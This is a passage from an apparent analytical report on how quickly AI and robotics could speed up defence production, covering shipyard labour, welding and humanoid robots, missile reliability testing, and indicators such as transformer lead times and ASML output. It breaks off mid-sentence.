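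Many of these recruits would only replace people who leave. In remarks quoted in Washington Maritime Careers' *SECNAV*, Phelan said that a quarter of shipyard workers can retire within five years and that AI and automation "do not replace the workforce". Welders, cutters, solderers and brazers are also a small part of the total. McKinsey's *Anchoring maritime talent* puts the need for them at up to 20,000 by 2033, so even a perfect welding robot would leave most of the vacancies open.

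Shipyards can hire workers faster than they can train them. Electric Boat took on 3,350 people at its two main sites in 2025 and planned to hire 8,000 in 2026, according to House Armed Services Committee Democrats' *Opening Statement*. But an American apprenticeship for an electrician, pipefitter or machinist usually lasts about four years, so an apprentice who started at the beginning of an eighteen-month lead would be less than halfway through when it ended. Narrow skills take much less time to learn. In wartime, car-body welders qualified to weld aircraft exhausts within weeks.

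Many trainees also drop out, according to NTSA's *Maritime Workforce Education Isn't Working, Report Finds*. Legis1's summary of a congressional hearing describes a deep shortage of master-level instructors. AI teachers could help with that shortage sooner than robots could help with the trade work itself.

### Welding robots

The most detailed results come from a robot that welds parts of offshore oil platforms in Tianjin, China. Its developer finished assembling the system in August 2025 and put it into service in June 2026, after nearly ten months of adjustment on site and almost 1,000 sets of welding experiments. According to Global Times' *China's first self-developed marine welding robot system enters service* (2026), it handles steel up to 70 millimetres thick, and more than 98 per cent of its welds passed their first inspection. The developer also claims an efficiency gain of over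 40 per cent. State media published these figures, which describe the testing period and don't show how the robot performs over months of ordinary production.

Suppose robots like this did half of a yard's welding, and the 40 per cent gain meant each worked 1.4 times as fast as a person. If every robot needed its own operator, the yard's welders would save only 14 per cent of their hours. If one operator could look after four robots, they would save 41 per cent. For a yard short of welders, the amount of supervision a robot needs therefore matters more than its speed.

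Other systems are at earlier stages or have less published data. A Chinese start-up says its AI welding robot already works in more than ten factories making ships, bridges and steel structures, according to Xinhua's *At your service* (2026). In the United States, the shipbuilder HII began a pilot at its Ingalls yard in August 2026 with equipment from South Korea's HD Hyundai. The machines recognise the workpiece and correct the position of the weld as they go, in areas where people still do most of the welding by hand. Naval Today's *HII, HD Hyundai bring intelligent welding to Ingalls shipyard* (2026) gives no figures for speed or errors.

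HII also signed a memorandum with Path Robotics in February 2026 to explore AI welding. It planned demonstrations that year and a full pilot in 2027 (Hernández Dalas, *HII partners with Path Robotics, GrayMatter Robotics to accelerate shipbuilding*, 2026). HII's output had already risen by 14 per cent in 2025, before either project started, and it aimed for another 15 per cent in 2026 (Naval Today, *HII signs deal with Path Robotics on AI welding*, 2026). Growth at that rate doubles output about every five years.

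### Confined spaces, one-off parts and rework

A robot in a car plant welds the same joint thousands of times along a path that engineers program once, because clamps hold every frame in the same position and nothing blocks the arm. Inside a submarine, a welder may have to lie behind a pipe and watch the weld in a mirror. The gap between the plates also varies along the seam, because heat from earlier welds has bent them slightly.

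Robots save little labour on one-off parts because each new weld has to be programmed. If it takes two hours to program a weld that a person could finish in one, the robot saves labour only when the yard repeats the weld several times. Rework is even harder to automate because every flaw has a different position and depth. Someone has to find the flaw, grind down to it without damaging the sound metal, and weld again. Welding errors are also harder to undo than errors in tasks like moving boxes, because a robot that burns a hole in a part may ruin it.

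Better AI could deal with much of this. A robot that can see the seam and plan its own path doesn't need a programmer and can adjust to an uneven gap, but it still has to fit into the space. Kawasaki has unveiled a four-legged welding robot, 60 centimetres long, that clings to steel hulls with electromagnets, but the company won't demonstrate it until 2027, according to Ubergizmo's *Kawasaki Four-Legged Robot Climbs Ship Hulls to Weld* (2026).

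Designers could also move work to places where robots can do it. Shipbuilders have a rule of thumb that a job that takes eight hours in a finished hull takes one in a workshop, where a robot arm has room to move. If a superintelligence redesigned a ship so that most welding happened in the workshop, it would save labour even before robots improved. The redesign couldn't do much for boats already under construction, which are the only ones a yard could deliver in the first two years.

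Computer-controlled machine tools have cut metal automatically for decades, and some plants leave them running overnight on batches of identical parts. People still write the cutting program, set up the clamps and measure the first part. Suppose a part takes ten hours to program, two to set up and three to cut. If AI wrote the program instantly, the human work on a single part would fall from 12 hours to two. On a batch of 100, AI would save the same ten hours, but the machine would still need 300 hours to cut the metal. AI would therefore help most with one-off parts and prototypes, and it would ease a shortage of machinists more than a shortage of machine tools.

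### General-purpose robots

Fixed robots already do a lot of factory work, but pipefitters and electricians move around, use many tools and rarely do the same job twice. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) assessed how well robots could do such varied tasks without human control. The table shows some of the evidence they had in February 2026.

| Task | Setting | Success | Speed | Human help |
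|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied warehouse items | Regular commercial use | Over 99% | Close to human | Takes over in rare cases |
| Plugging connectors into battery packs | Battery factory | 99%, company claim | Human, company claim | Not reported |
| Sorting packages | One-hour demonstration | About 95% | A quarter of human | None needed to recover from errors |
| Turning a key in a lock | Demonstration | About 52% across a set of similar challenges | A fifth of human | Not reported |
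| Assembling a simple shelf | Laboratory | Not reported | Not reported | A person drives the screws |

Only the first two results in the table are working deployments. The connectors at the battery maker CATL hang on flexible cables that twist and sag, so the robot's task there is closer to an electrician's work than any other in the table. But the robot handles the same few connectors in the same places all day. Rivière and Denain consider the main weakness to be transfer, the ability to handle objects and places that were not in the training data. Few of the industrial demonstrations tested this ability.

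Slow robots may still be useful because they can work longer hours than people. A robot that runs 20 hours a day, seven days a week, can do as much as a person working 40 hours a week if it takes no more than 3.5 times as long on each task. The package-sorting robot fell just short of that standard.

Errors are a bigger problem in long jobs. If a robot gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, it will complete a 100-step job without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent, that rises to 90 per cent. A robot that notices and corrects its own mistakes can do much better, but it may miss some, such as weld defects that can't be seen from the surface.

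Robots have improved since February, and more of them have reached factories. According to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026), the Chinese company AgiBot has placed groups of robots on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts. Counterpoint does not give their speed or error rates. It describes carrying, sorting and inspecting as the tasks closest to routine use. Robots that did these tasks would free some factory workers but few skilled tradespeople.

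### Whether control or hardware holds robots back

Binder argues that robots have good bodies but lack intelligence. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over fifty years, but engineers had to program every movement in advance. Similar hardware can do skilled work when people control it remotely. Operators have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later to build underwater structures and perform surgery.

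He also points to amputees who farm and weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. If a person can weld with that, a clever enough AI should be able to weld with a simple gripper. Robots don't need to hold tools made for hands, because engineers can bolt the tool to the robot's arm.

If a skilled person can do a job by operating a robot remotely but the robot's own software can't, the software is the limitation. In the historical cases, people did many jobs with remote manipulators, but they used them where nobody could safely go and accepted slow, expensive work. The prosthesis example is weaker evidence, since most people with a split hook also have a natural hand, shoulders, balance and a sense of how hard they are pushing.

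*Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a RAND security paper (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), also treats control as the decisive step. It raises the concern that an enemy could take over robots in homes and workplaces. A robot with good mobility, dexterous hands and enough onboard computing power might need only a software update to carry out almost any physical action. The paper describes a generally capable robot as plausible in the near future, though it says developers still have many problems to solve.

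Their proposed safeguards would have manufacturers give each robot only the strength, reach, sensors and computing power its job requires, because a hijacked robot vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hijacked humanoid. With these hardware limits, a software update could not turn a vacuum cleaner into a welder. A country that adopted the safeguards would be safer from hijacked robots but would have fewer machines to convert in a military emergency.

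Arguing against Cotra, Lee describes a robot business whose hardware worked without any major breakthrough (Cotra and Lee). Its robots still had to become more reliable and easier to repair, people had to maintain them, and the profits were thin. He makes a similar point about Waymo, which has working self-driving cars but will need years to replace most taxis. Both firms had to make money and win approval from regulators. A government in an arms race could ignore profits and waive many of the rules, but its robots would break down just as often.

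Suppose a million robots each work 140 hours a week and break down once every 500 hours. They would need 280,000 repairs a week. At four hours per repair, that would take 28,000 full-time technicians. If the robots broke down every 100 hours, they would need 140,000 technicians, more than half the number of workers the Navy wants to recruit in a decade. Robots could eventually repair each other, but the early ones would need repairs from the skilled workers they were meant to replace.

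Touch is also a weakness for robots. A person turning a key feels when it catches, while many robots have to judge this by sight. Better control can partly make up for this, as robots with simple grippers have shown on some precise tasks. Overall, Binder's case is strong for welding in a workshop, machine loading and materials handling, where suitable machines exist, but weaker for wiring and pipework inside a hull, which need a small, mobile machine with good hands that can survive heat, dust and knocks.

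### Novices with an AI instructor

People already have good hands, so a state with superintelligence but few robots would probably start by directing human workers. In Forethought's note, Davidson and Hadshar imagine workers carrying phones with cameras and microphones. AI would watch each person, give advice in real time, improve the factory's overall process and coordinate everyone as plans changed. They roughly estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold.

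The table sets their three factors beside more cautious values.

| Source of the gain | Davidson and Hadshar | Cautious value | Basis for the cautious value |
|---|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | 1.5 | Lower end of the gap between a firm's best and average workers |
| Better-run organisations | 3 | 1.5 | Gap between the best tenth of American plants and the average, using the same inputs |
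| More manual workers | 2 | 1.6 | Twice the workers with the same machines |
| Combined | about 10 | about 3.6 | |

Davidson and Hadshar base the first factor on pay, which ranges from $13 to $26 an hour for American labourers, and on studies in which a firm's best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. They also allow for AI making workers better than today's best. For the second, they say top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. Some of that advantage may come from better machines, which AI advice would not supply, and from better workers, whom the first factor already counts.

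The third factor assumes that large numbers of office workers move to manual jobs. If labour accounts for two-thirds of output and the elasticity of substitution is one, doubling the workforce without adding machines raises output by a factor of 1.6. Plants that now run a single shift could raise output by more than that by adding a second.

Even the cautious total is a large gain for a state that has built nothing new, and it is close to the top of the range for what perfect know-how might have added to American aircraft production in 1942. But it depends on suppliers keeping up, because workers who assemble missiles 3.6 times as fast need 3.6 times as many motors and seekers.

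AI guidance would help more in some trades than in others. Much of an electrician's skill is knowing which cable goes where and what to check before switching on the power, and AI can supply that knowledge through an earpiece. A pipefitter has to measure, plan the bends and choose the order of assembly, which AI could also do. Welding depends more on manual skill. AI can tell a novice that the torch is moving too fast, but by then the weld may already have a flaw, so the novice still needs practice.

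Mistakes by inexperienced people can cancel out the benefit of extra labour. Oakley reports that an inexperienced shipbuilder and an unstable design caused extensive rework on the Coast Guard's Offshore Patrol Cutters and helped delay the first ship by more than five years. AI supervision might catch such errors early. A good test of AI guidance would compare novices with and without it on real jobs, and count hours of rework as well as time to finish.

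### How fast robot production could grow

Estimates of how many humanoid robots companies ship differ widely, as the table shows for recent periods.

| Period | Humanoids shipped worldwide | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | over 13,000 | Omdia |
| 2025 | about 16,000 | Epoch AI |
| First half of 2026 | about 19,100 | TechNode |
| First half of 2026 | over 22,000 | Counterpoint |
| First nine months of 2026 | over 38,000 | Counterpoint |

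The Omdia figure comes from Fortune (2026), which adds that Tesla and Figure, two leading American makers, each shipped a few hundred or fewer. The lower figure for 2026 comes from TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026), and the nine-month total from Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) cites a Chinese industry report with a much higher number, over 40,000 from China alone in the first half of the year. The companies that count robots may define humanoids differently.

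They also disagree about what the robots do. Counterpoint finds that over 60 per cent of the robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and training data collection. Another 13 per cent, or about 2,900 robots, went to manufacturing, and 5 per cent went to logistics. TechNode reports that more than 70 per cent went to "industrial and commercial" uses, a category that might include robots hired out to perform or greet customers. On either count, few of the robots do skilled trade work.

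Shipments have grown faster than some analysts expected. Fortune reported in June that Morgan Stanley expected Chinese sales of about 28,000 in all of 2026, but world shipments, most of them Chinese, passed 38,000 by the end of September. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts over 510,000 a year by 2030.

Those forecasts assume gradual improvement. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, ask what would happen if, at the end of 2027, robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and demand for them became almost unlimited. They think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, and more than 15 million possible only if things went unusually well.

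Building new factories accounts for much of the delay. A robot plant takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries, though converting a Western car plant might take six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 times the floor space of Tesla's Texas plant.

The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Manufacturers make about 3 million reducers of one important type a year, and a simple humanoid needs six, so current output could supply at most 500,000 robots a year if all of it went into humanoids. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers per robot and cut the maximum to about 170,000. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least quadruple by 2030 and think it could grow 10- to 30-fold under extreme demand, because making reducers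 requires neither clean rooms nor the extreme precision of chipmaking.

Their estimate assumes human managers and leaves out robots that help build other robots, so it is a baseline for superintelligence rather than a limit. In the *AI 2027* scenario, production reaches a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, by the end of 2028, though that figure includes robots other than humanoids. A commenter on *How quickly could robots scale up* guesses that production would reach a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence. To get there from 50,000 a year, output would have to double about every 25 days, but a new robot factory takes at least six months to build, even in China. The guess therefore depends on factories or robots very different from today's.

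The defence trades could manage with far fewer robots. If one robot could do a skilled worker's job for three times the hours, about 83,000 would match all 250,000 people the Navy wants its suppliers and yards to hire. Counterpoint forecasts production of just over 50,000 robots in 2026, and at that rate 83,000 would take less than two years. That number is also within the reducer ceiling, even for robots with complicated hands. The number of robots would limit an industrial explosion long before it limited shipbuilding. The yards lack a robot that can do the work, and the Tianjin welder took ten months of adjustment before it could do one part of it. Its developers ran about three sets of experiments a day, so a state with more test rigs and better AI could probably have finished sooner.

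## Whether simulation can replace physical testing

Like the Tianjin welding robot, new weapons go through a long series of trials before they work reliably. People who expect a fast buildup can reply that superintelligent engineers would need far fewer trials, because they would find most faults by simulation and break fewer prototypes. In the hypothetical ten-year weapons programme at the start of the report, testing took up most of the remaining time once AI had sped up the other steps.

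### What tests are for

Better simulation saves the most time on tests that engineers run to check a simulation. For example, they measure the lift on a scale model of a wing in a wind tunnel, compare it with the lift they calculated, and correct the calculation if the two differ. Once the two match across a range of speeds and angles, they can calculate the cases in between instead of testing them.

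Testers also look for failures that nobody expected. If a simulation treats a cable connector as a perfect joint, more computing will not reveal that the connector shakes loose. Testers therefore heat, freeze and shake the whole missile to see what breaks. A superintelligence could think of many more possible faults than human engineers do, but it would still have to find out which of them a particular factory's missiles had.

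A military also needs to know how often a weapon works. That depends on small differences between units, such as a bubble in the propellant or a weak solder joint, so testers have to test many units. And because propellant, seals and batteries deteriorate, they need to know whether a missile will still work after years in a depot.

### How many trials it takes to show reliability

Suppose each missile works with probability *R*. The chance that *n* missiles in a row all work is *R*^*n*. To be 95 per cent confident that *R* is at least 0.95, testers need a run of successes so long that a missile with a reliability of exactly 0.95 would manage it no more than 5 per cent of the time:

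0.95^*n* ≤ 0.05.

With 58 trials the left side is 0.051, which is slightly too high. With 59 it is 0.048, so the testers need 59 trials without a failure.

| Reliability to show with 95% confidence | Trials without a failure | Chance that a 99% reliable missile passes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 87% |
| 90% | 29 | 75% |
| 95% | 59 | 55% |
| 99% | 299 | 5% |

Even an excellent missile would fail the 59-trial test nearly half the time. Testers can allow one failure, but then they need 93 trials.

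These numbers are manageable for cheap weapons. Fifty-nine cruise missiles would cost about $13 million at the US Air Force's target price of $218,000 each, and a plant making 8,000 a year would build them in three days. The same number of Patriot interceptors would cost about $236 million and take five weeks of 2025 output.

Militaries settle for much less evidence when a weapon is very expensive. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* reports that the US Navy's hypersonic missile programme bought only four complete missiles for flight tests in its prototype phase. Four successes out of four would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the missile's reliability is at least 47 per cent. Engineers supplement flight tests with calculations and ground tests of components, so they already depend heavily on models.

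Earlier data from similar systems can also reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose an older missile with mostly the same parts has flown successfully 40 times, and the testers count each of those flights as half a trial. They would then need 38 new successes instead of 58, using a standard Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every level of reliability as equally likely.

A trusted simulation can save even more physical tests. Suppose that, after simulating a design, engineers think there is an 80 per cent chance that it is sound and works 99 per cent of the time, and a 20 per cent chance that it has a hidden flaw and works only 80 per cent of the time. Eight successful tests in a row would make them more than 95 per cent sure the design was sound. If they had started at only 50 per cent, they would need 14.

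The 80 per cent figure is hard to justify. It has to come from a record of how often designs that passed the simulation also passed physical tests. A new superintelligence would have no such record, though it could build one quickly by predicting the results of tests that other people were already running.

Testers can also learn more by measuring how close each unit came to failing. If they burst ten motor cases, and the average bursting pressure is at least 2.9 standard deviations above the pressure a case must survive, they have shown 95 per cent reliability with the same confidence as 59 passes. But this assumes the strengths follow a bell curve. If one case in fifteen has a bad weld, ten tests could easily miss the defect.

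### The T-7A trainer

The T-7A, a training jet that Boeing and the Swedish firm Saab developed for the US Air Force, became a showcase for digital design. *Computer screen to first flight in three years* (Jackson, 2020), an article for Boeing's website, said the aircraft had gone from computer screen to first flight in 36 months, with 80 per cent fewer assembly hours and half the usual software development time. Boeing expected to deliver the first aircraft in 2023. Military Times (2021) reported that calculating the airflow by computer instead of using wind-tunnel models had saved seven to nine months.

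GAO's *Advanced Pilot Trainer* (2023) reports that suppliers drill the holes in each part so precisely that workers no longer have to drill tens of thousands of them, which plausibly explains the saving in assembly. But the 80 per cent figure comes from Boeing and covers only a handful of test aircraft.

The aircraft that flew after three years was also a prototype. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, the later test aircraft have a redesigned wing and tail, and different flight software, electrical systems and escape systems. The differences are so large that the office won't use the prototypes' flight data in its final evaluation.

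The escape system caused some of the longest delays. When a pilot ejects, an explosive cord shatters the canopy. Early tests suggested that the blast would cause concussion in more than 20 per cent of ejections, while the Air Force's limit was 5 per cent. Officials told GAO that there was little test data on brain injuries from blasts in enclosed spaces, and few ways to assess them. Engineers therefore had little to base a simulation on, and had to put dummies in a cockpit, fire it down a track on a sled, and eject them. By the autumn of 2025 the programme had completed 17 of 22 such tests, according to DOT&E's *T-7A Advanced Pilot Training (APT)*.

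When the aircraft flew at steep angles to the oncoming air, unexpected airflow also moved the wings in ways the designers did not want. An engineer on the programme told GAO that neither wind tunnels nor computer models predict such behaviour well. Air Force experts expected Boeing to need five or six more versions of the flight software, each taking about six months.

Other delays had little to do with the limits of simulation. Between October 2019 and February 2023, Boeing flew only 42 per cent of 794 planned test flights because of weather, maintenance and operational problems. Each of its two prototypes flew about once a week, and Boeing took parts from one to keep the other flying. More than 15 months passed between two sled tests, partly because Boeing and the Air Force disagreed about how to apply the injury standard. The seven further tests that officials wanted would have taken almost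 nine years at that pace, but would take less than two at the three-month intervals the Air Force planned.

The Air Force approved production on 23 April 2026 (McDonald, *USAF gives 'Milestone C' production approval to T-7A trainer aircraft*), 28 months later than planned in 2018. In 2023 officials expected to complete the government's development testing in fiscal year 2025, but GAO now reports that most of it will finish by April 2028 and the rest by May 2029.

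Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, called the promise of digital design "over-hyped", according to Defense One's *Tardy Training Jet Reveals Limits of Digital Design, Air Force Says* (2023). He said it did not help engineers understand how a design would work if it was unlike anything they had done before. The training jet's record supports him on the escape system and on steep-angle flight. But the programme has never had a digital twin, a simulation that engineers keep updating with test data, so it has not tested the best available methods. Much of the delay came from spare parts, software and slow decisions, and AI could probably have reduced that part of it.

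### Reusable rockets

SpaceX took almost the opposite approach with Starship, a very large reusable rocket. The company builds rockets quickly, flies them, and uses what it learns from the explosions to improve the next ones. In 2025 it had three failures in a row before recovering with flights in August and October, according to Via Satellite's *SpaceX's IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company's Financials* (2026). The 14th test flight, in September 2026, was the first to reach orbit, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test* (2026), although some earlier flights had deliberately stopped just short of orbit.

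On the 15th flight, in November, the launch tower caught the returning upper stage for the first time, according to Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch* (2026). The booster came down in the sea, but the tower had caught boosters on three earlier flights. The boosters of SpaceX's smaller Falcon rockets also crashed repeatedly before the first successful landing. Falcon rockets now have a mission success rate above 99 per cent, according to the company's prospectus, cited by Fortune (2026).

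This method worked, but it took time and money. SpaceX made its 15 flights over 43 months, about one every three months. At that rate, an eighteen-month lead would allow six flights. The News puts total spending on Starship at over $15 billion. A missile is far smaller, so a state could fly many more of them in the same time. The approach also suits weapons without crews, because the only losses in a crash are money and hardware. The T-7A's engineers could not risk pilots' lives to find out whether the ejection seat worked.

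### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

Nuclear warheads are the closest example of simulation replacing full-scale testing. The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear explosions before it stopped in 1992. Under a programme called stockpile stewardship, its weapons laboratories then had to judge by other means whether ageing warheads would still work.

Scientists adjusted their computer codes until the codes reproduced the recorded results of past nuclear explosions, then used them to estimate what a corroded part or a replacement component would do. They also still run experiments. They take apart a sample of warheads each year, X-ray mock warheads as they implode, and compress plutonium with explosives without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction.

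Simulation works best for warheads that closely resemble ones a country has already exploded. American officials have said that the W93, a new warhead, will rely on previously tested nuclear designs. A superintelligence could similarly use decades of firing records to improve an existing missile with few new tests. It would have much less relevant data for a radically new weapon, and many of the military gains people expect from superintelligence depend on such weapons.

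### Faster simulations and automated laboratories

Machine learning has made some simulations much faster. GraphCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind published in 2023, produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute and beat the leading conventional system on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. But it learned from about four decades of weather records, far more data than exists for most weapons.

Where measurements are scarce, researchers often train the AI on conventional simulations instead. MeshGraphNets, an earlier DeepMind model, predicts how air flows around a wing or how a metal plate bends, 10 to 100 times faster than the simulations it learned from. Engineers could use it to compare many more designs, but any mistakes in the original simulations would carry over into its predictions.

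Some claims of faster simulation are also exaggerated. In Understanding AI's *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*, a physicist writes that the advantage of AI methods in his field usually disappeared when he compared them with the best conventional ones. In a 2024 review, he and a colleague examined 76 papers that reported machine learning outperforming a standard method on fluid problems. Sixty of them had compared it with a weak version of the conventional approach.

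Automated laboratories speed up physical experiments themselves. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had directed a robotic laboratory through more than 36,000 protein-making reactions in six rounds, cutting the cost of making the protein by 40 per cent. The robots could run thousands of reactions side by side because each was tiny, which is not possible with rocket motor tests. James Zou, a Stanford data scientist, told Hall for *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that such laboratories can still automate only a few kinds of experiment, mostly in chemistry.

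Robots can also run experiments faster than researchers can interpret the results. A 2023 paper reported that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the measurements and argued that the lab had made no new materials.

Some scientists already report that testing is falling behind. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25 per cent said it had shrunk. About 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved towards later stages such as experiments and data collection. Of those who saved time, 46 per cent spent more than a quarter of that time checking the AI's output, according to Hall.

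The backlog can grow even as discovery speeds up, as it would if AI doubled the number of hypotheses and laboratories tested 20 per cent more of them. In a survey reported in *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), 98 per cent of scientists expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field. Both surveys probably over-represent enthusiasts, since one drew its respondents from online panels and the other from members of a ChatGPT plan for academics.

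### Choosing better tests and running more at once

Choosing the right test matters more when the backlog is large. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) recommends weighing how plausible an idea is, what it would take to examine, and how much uncertainty the result would remove. Suppose a rocket motor fails and there are 16 possible causes. Checking them one at a time could take 15 tests, but if each test can rule out half of the remaining causes, four tests are enough. A superintelligence would probably be very good at designing such tests.

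A state could also run more tests in parallel, if it had enough prototypes and had built the test ranges in advance, as Lavelle recommends in his Modern War Institute essay. Money should not be an obstacle. Steckler cites a RAND estimate that testing and evaluation account for 15 per cent of the cost of developing guided weapons, so doubling the test budget would raise the development cost by only 15 per cent.

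Parallel testing works well for measuring reliability, because 59 missiles can fly in the same week. It helps less when engineers need one result before they can design the next test, as with trial runs of wafers in a chip plant. They can build several versions at once, but this helps only if they can guess which ones are worth testing.

In wartime a state can also accept more failures. Ukraine has cut its approval time for uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. A soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." That is sensible for a cheap drone when many others are available, but it would be riskier for an interceptor that is a city's only defence against ballistic missiles.

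Rushing can also cause delays. Developers of THAAD, an American missile-defence system, began flight tests in 1995 and had years of failures, which the manufacturer blamed on hurried development and poor quality control. The Army did not field the system until 2008. After problems in hypersonic missile tests, the US Army and Navy stopped production until the weapon worked. GAO reports that the resulting swings in production made it hard for the manufacturer to keep the same workers in the same jobs, so they learned less from one batch to the next.

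However, a military can sometimes field a weapon before testing is finished. The aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* began its second deployment in 2025, although the Navy does not expect to complete the ship's initial operational testing until 2028. A state in a hurry could likewise issue missiles while testing continued, provided it could afford to repair or discard them if testers found a fault.

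### Tests that take a fixed time

Ageing is the hardest thing to test quickly. Engineers speed it up with heat, using the rule of thumb that chemical reactions run about twice as fast for every 10 °C rise in temperature. By that rule, propellant stored at 60 °C would age 16 times as fast as at 20 °C, and ten years of ageing at 20 °C would take seven and a half months. But heat can also set off reactions that would never happen in a depot, and steady heat doesn't produce the cracks that form as a missile warms and cools every day. Testers therefore keep some missiles in ordinary storage and check them over the years.

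A state that planned to fire its missiles within two years could skip much of this testing. At the same rate, six weeks in the oven would imitate two years of storage. The risk would come later, if there was no war and the missiles stayed in the depots.

Wear also takes time to appear. Running ten engines for 100 hours each gives 1,000 hours of testing, but it doesn't show what happens to a bearing after 500 hours. This matters for ships, aircraft, generators and factory robots, but much less for a cruise missile, whose engine may need to run for only an hour or two.

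Some faults appear only when an enemy tries to defeat the weapon. The Pentagon fielded Switchblade drones quickly under its Replicator programme, but they underperformed in Ukraine because earlier tests had not prepared them for the jamming there, according to Steckler. Testers can reproduce recorded jamming, but however good their simulations are, they can't test a missile against a method the enemy has not yet used.

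## Measurements that would show AI is speeding up physical production

Each year, researchers could repeat many of the measurements used in this dispute, including the wait for a transformer, ASML's output and the number of tests a missile needs. If superintelligence speeds up production as much as Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* predict, some of these numbers should start to change within months of factories adopting it. Eight indicators would be especially useful, but nobody yet collects all of them.

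### From a finished design to a working weapon

The most direct indicator is the time from design freeze, when engineers stop changing a weapon, to the day the military accepts the first unit. This excludes design work, which both sides expect AI to shorten. GAO publishes a longer interval, from a programme's start until the weapon is first available for use. In July 2026, 43 major American programmes that had reached that point had averaged 132 months, and another 17 expected to average 149.

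These averages don't prove that programmes are getting slower, because quick programmes leave the unfinished group early and slow ones stay in it. They would also take years to show any speedup from AI, because a weapon that entered service in 2026 after 11 years of work was started in 2015. Analysts would see a change sooner if they grouped weapons by the year of design freeze and followed each group.

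A second indicator is the number of physical tests a design needs before it qualifies. There is no general baseline because weapons differ so much. The T-7A trainer needed 22 sled tests for its escape system alone. GAO found that few programmes had digital twins that fully met its standards, and few tested a complete digital prototype, so simulation has had little chance to reduce physical testing. Analysts would also have to track failures in service, because a military can cut testing by accepting more risk.

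For new plants, the indicator is the time from groundbreaking until the plant reaches its planned output. Measuring only the time to opening would have made the Mesquite shell plant look like a success. VerWey's averages for chip fabs are the best baseline, but his data stop in 2020 and would need updating before they could show any effect of AI.

### Waiting times and prices for transformers

The consultancy Wood Mackenzie surveys how long buyers wait for grid equipment. Its *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* puts the average wait for a transformer at about 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024. By the second quarter of 2025, the average wait was 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for the units that connect power stations to the grid, according to POWER Magazine.

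Transformer waits reported in 2026 had not returned to 2021 levels. In January the head of Hitachi Energy, the largest transformer maker, said customers waited up to 40 months, according to S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* (2026). Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* puts the wait at more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 for the largest. In November, Seattle DJC's *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid* reported that an order could take more than three years.

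These figures mix averages with worst cases, so they don't form a single series. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) averages waits by transformer type rather than voltage, so a shift in orders towards bigger units could lengthen the average wait without any factory slowing down. Demand for large substation transformers has also more than doubled since 2019, according to POWER Magazine. Analysts therefore need to know how many transformers factories deliver as well as how long customers wait.

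The supply of parts can also limit how quickly equipment is delivered. Patel (2026), in *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion*, reports two-year lead times for bushings, the insulated fittings that carry current through a transformer's metal tank. Faster assembly would not help a customer whose transformer was waiting for bushings.

Prices can also show whether a bottleneck is easing. *Explosive growth from substitution*, an essay on the Industrial Revolution, points out that population, wages and capital all grew quickly after 1750 while land rents stayed almost flat. If land had still limited growth, rents should have soared. The essay's explanation is that coal had taken over much of the work that once depended on farmland and woodland.

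By the same test, transformers are still a bottleneck. POWER Magazine reports that power transformers cost 77 per cent more than in 2019. Higher steel and copper prices could explain part of the increase, but Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* finds that suppliers' margins on power transformers have quadrupled. If AI relieved the shortage, margins should fall while deliveries rise.

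### The Samsung engineer's list

The Samsung engineer who forecast that AI would raise the growth of chip output by only 20 to 30 per cent also listed five developments that would change his mind. The easiest to measure is a rise in ASML's output of EUV machines from about 65 a year to more than 200 within two years. That would mean output doubling about every 15 months, close to the one-year doubling in *AI 2027*. ASML currently plans to make only about 110 machines in 2028.

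His threshold is far above his own forecast. If AI made ASML's planned growth of 30 per cent a year a fifth to three-tenths faster, the company would make 120 to 126 machines in 2028. An AI-driven rise to 160 would contradict his forecast without meeting his condition for abandoning it. Output well above 126 should count as evidence for the fast view, provided that AI caused the increase.

That proviso matters because ASML is already speeding up in response to orders. It sold 67 new lithography machines of all kinds in the first quarter of 2026 and 86 in the second, according to ASML (2026), and 113 in the third, according to Evertiq. Quarterly sales vary, but some customers have asked about placing orders for 2029 and 2030.

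The other four items on the list are:

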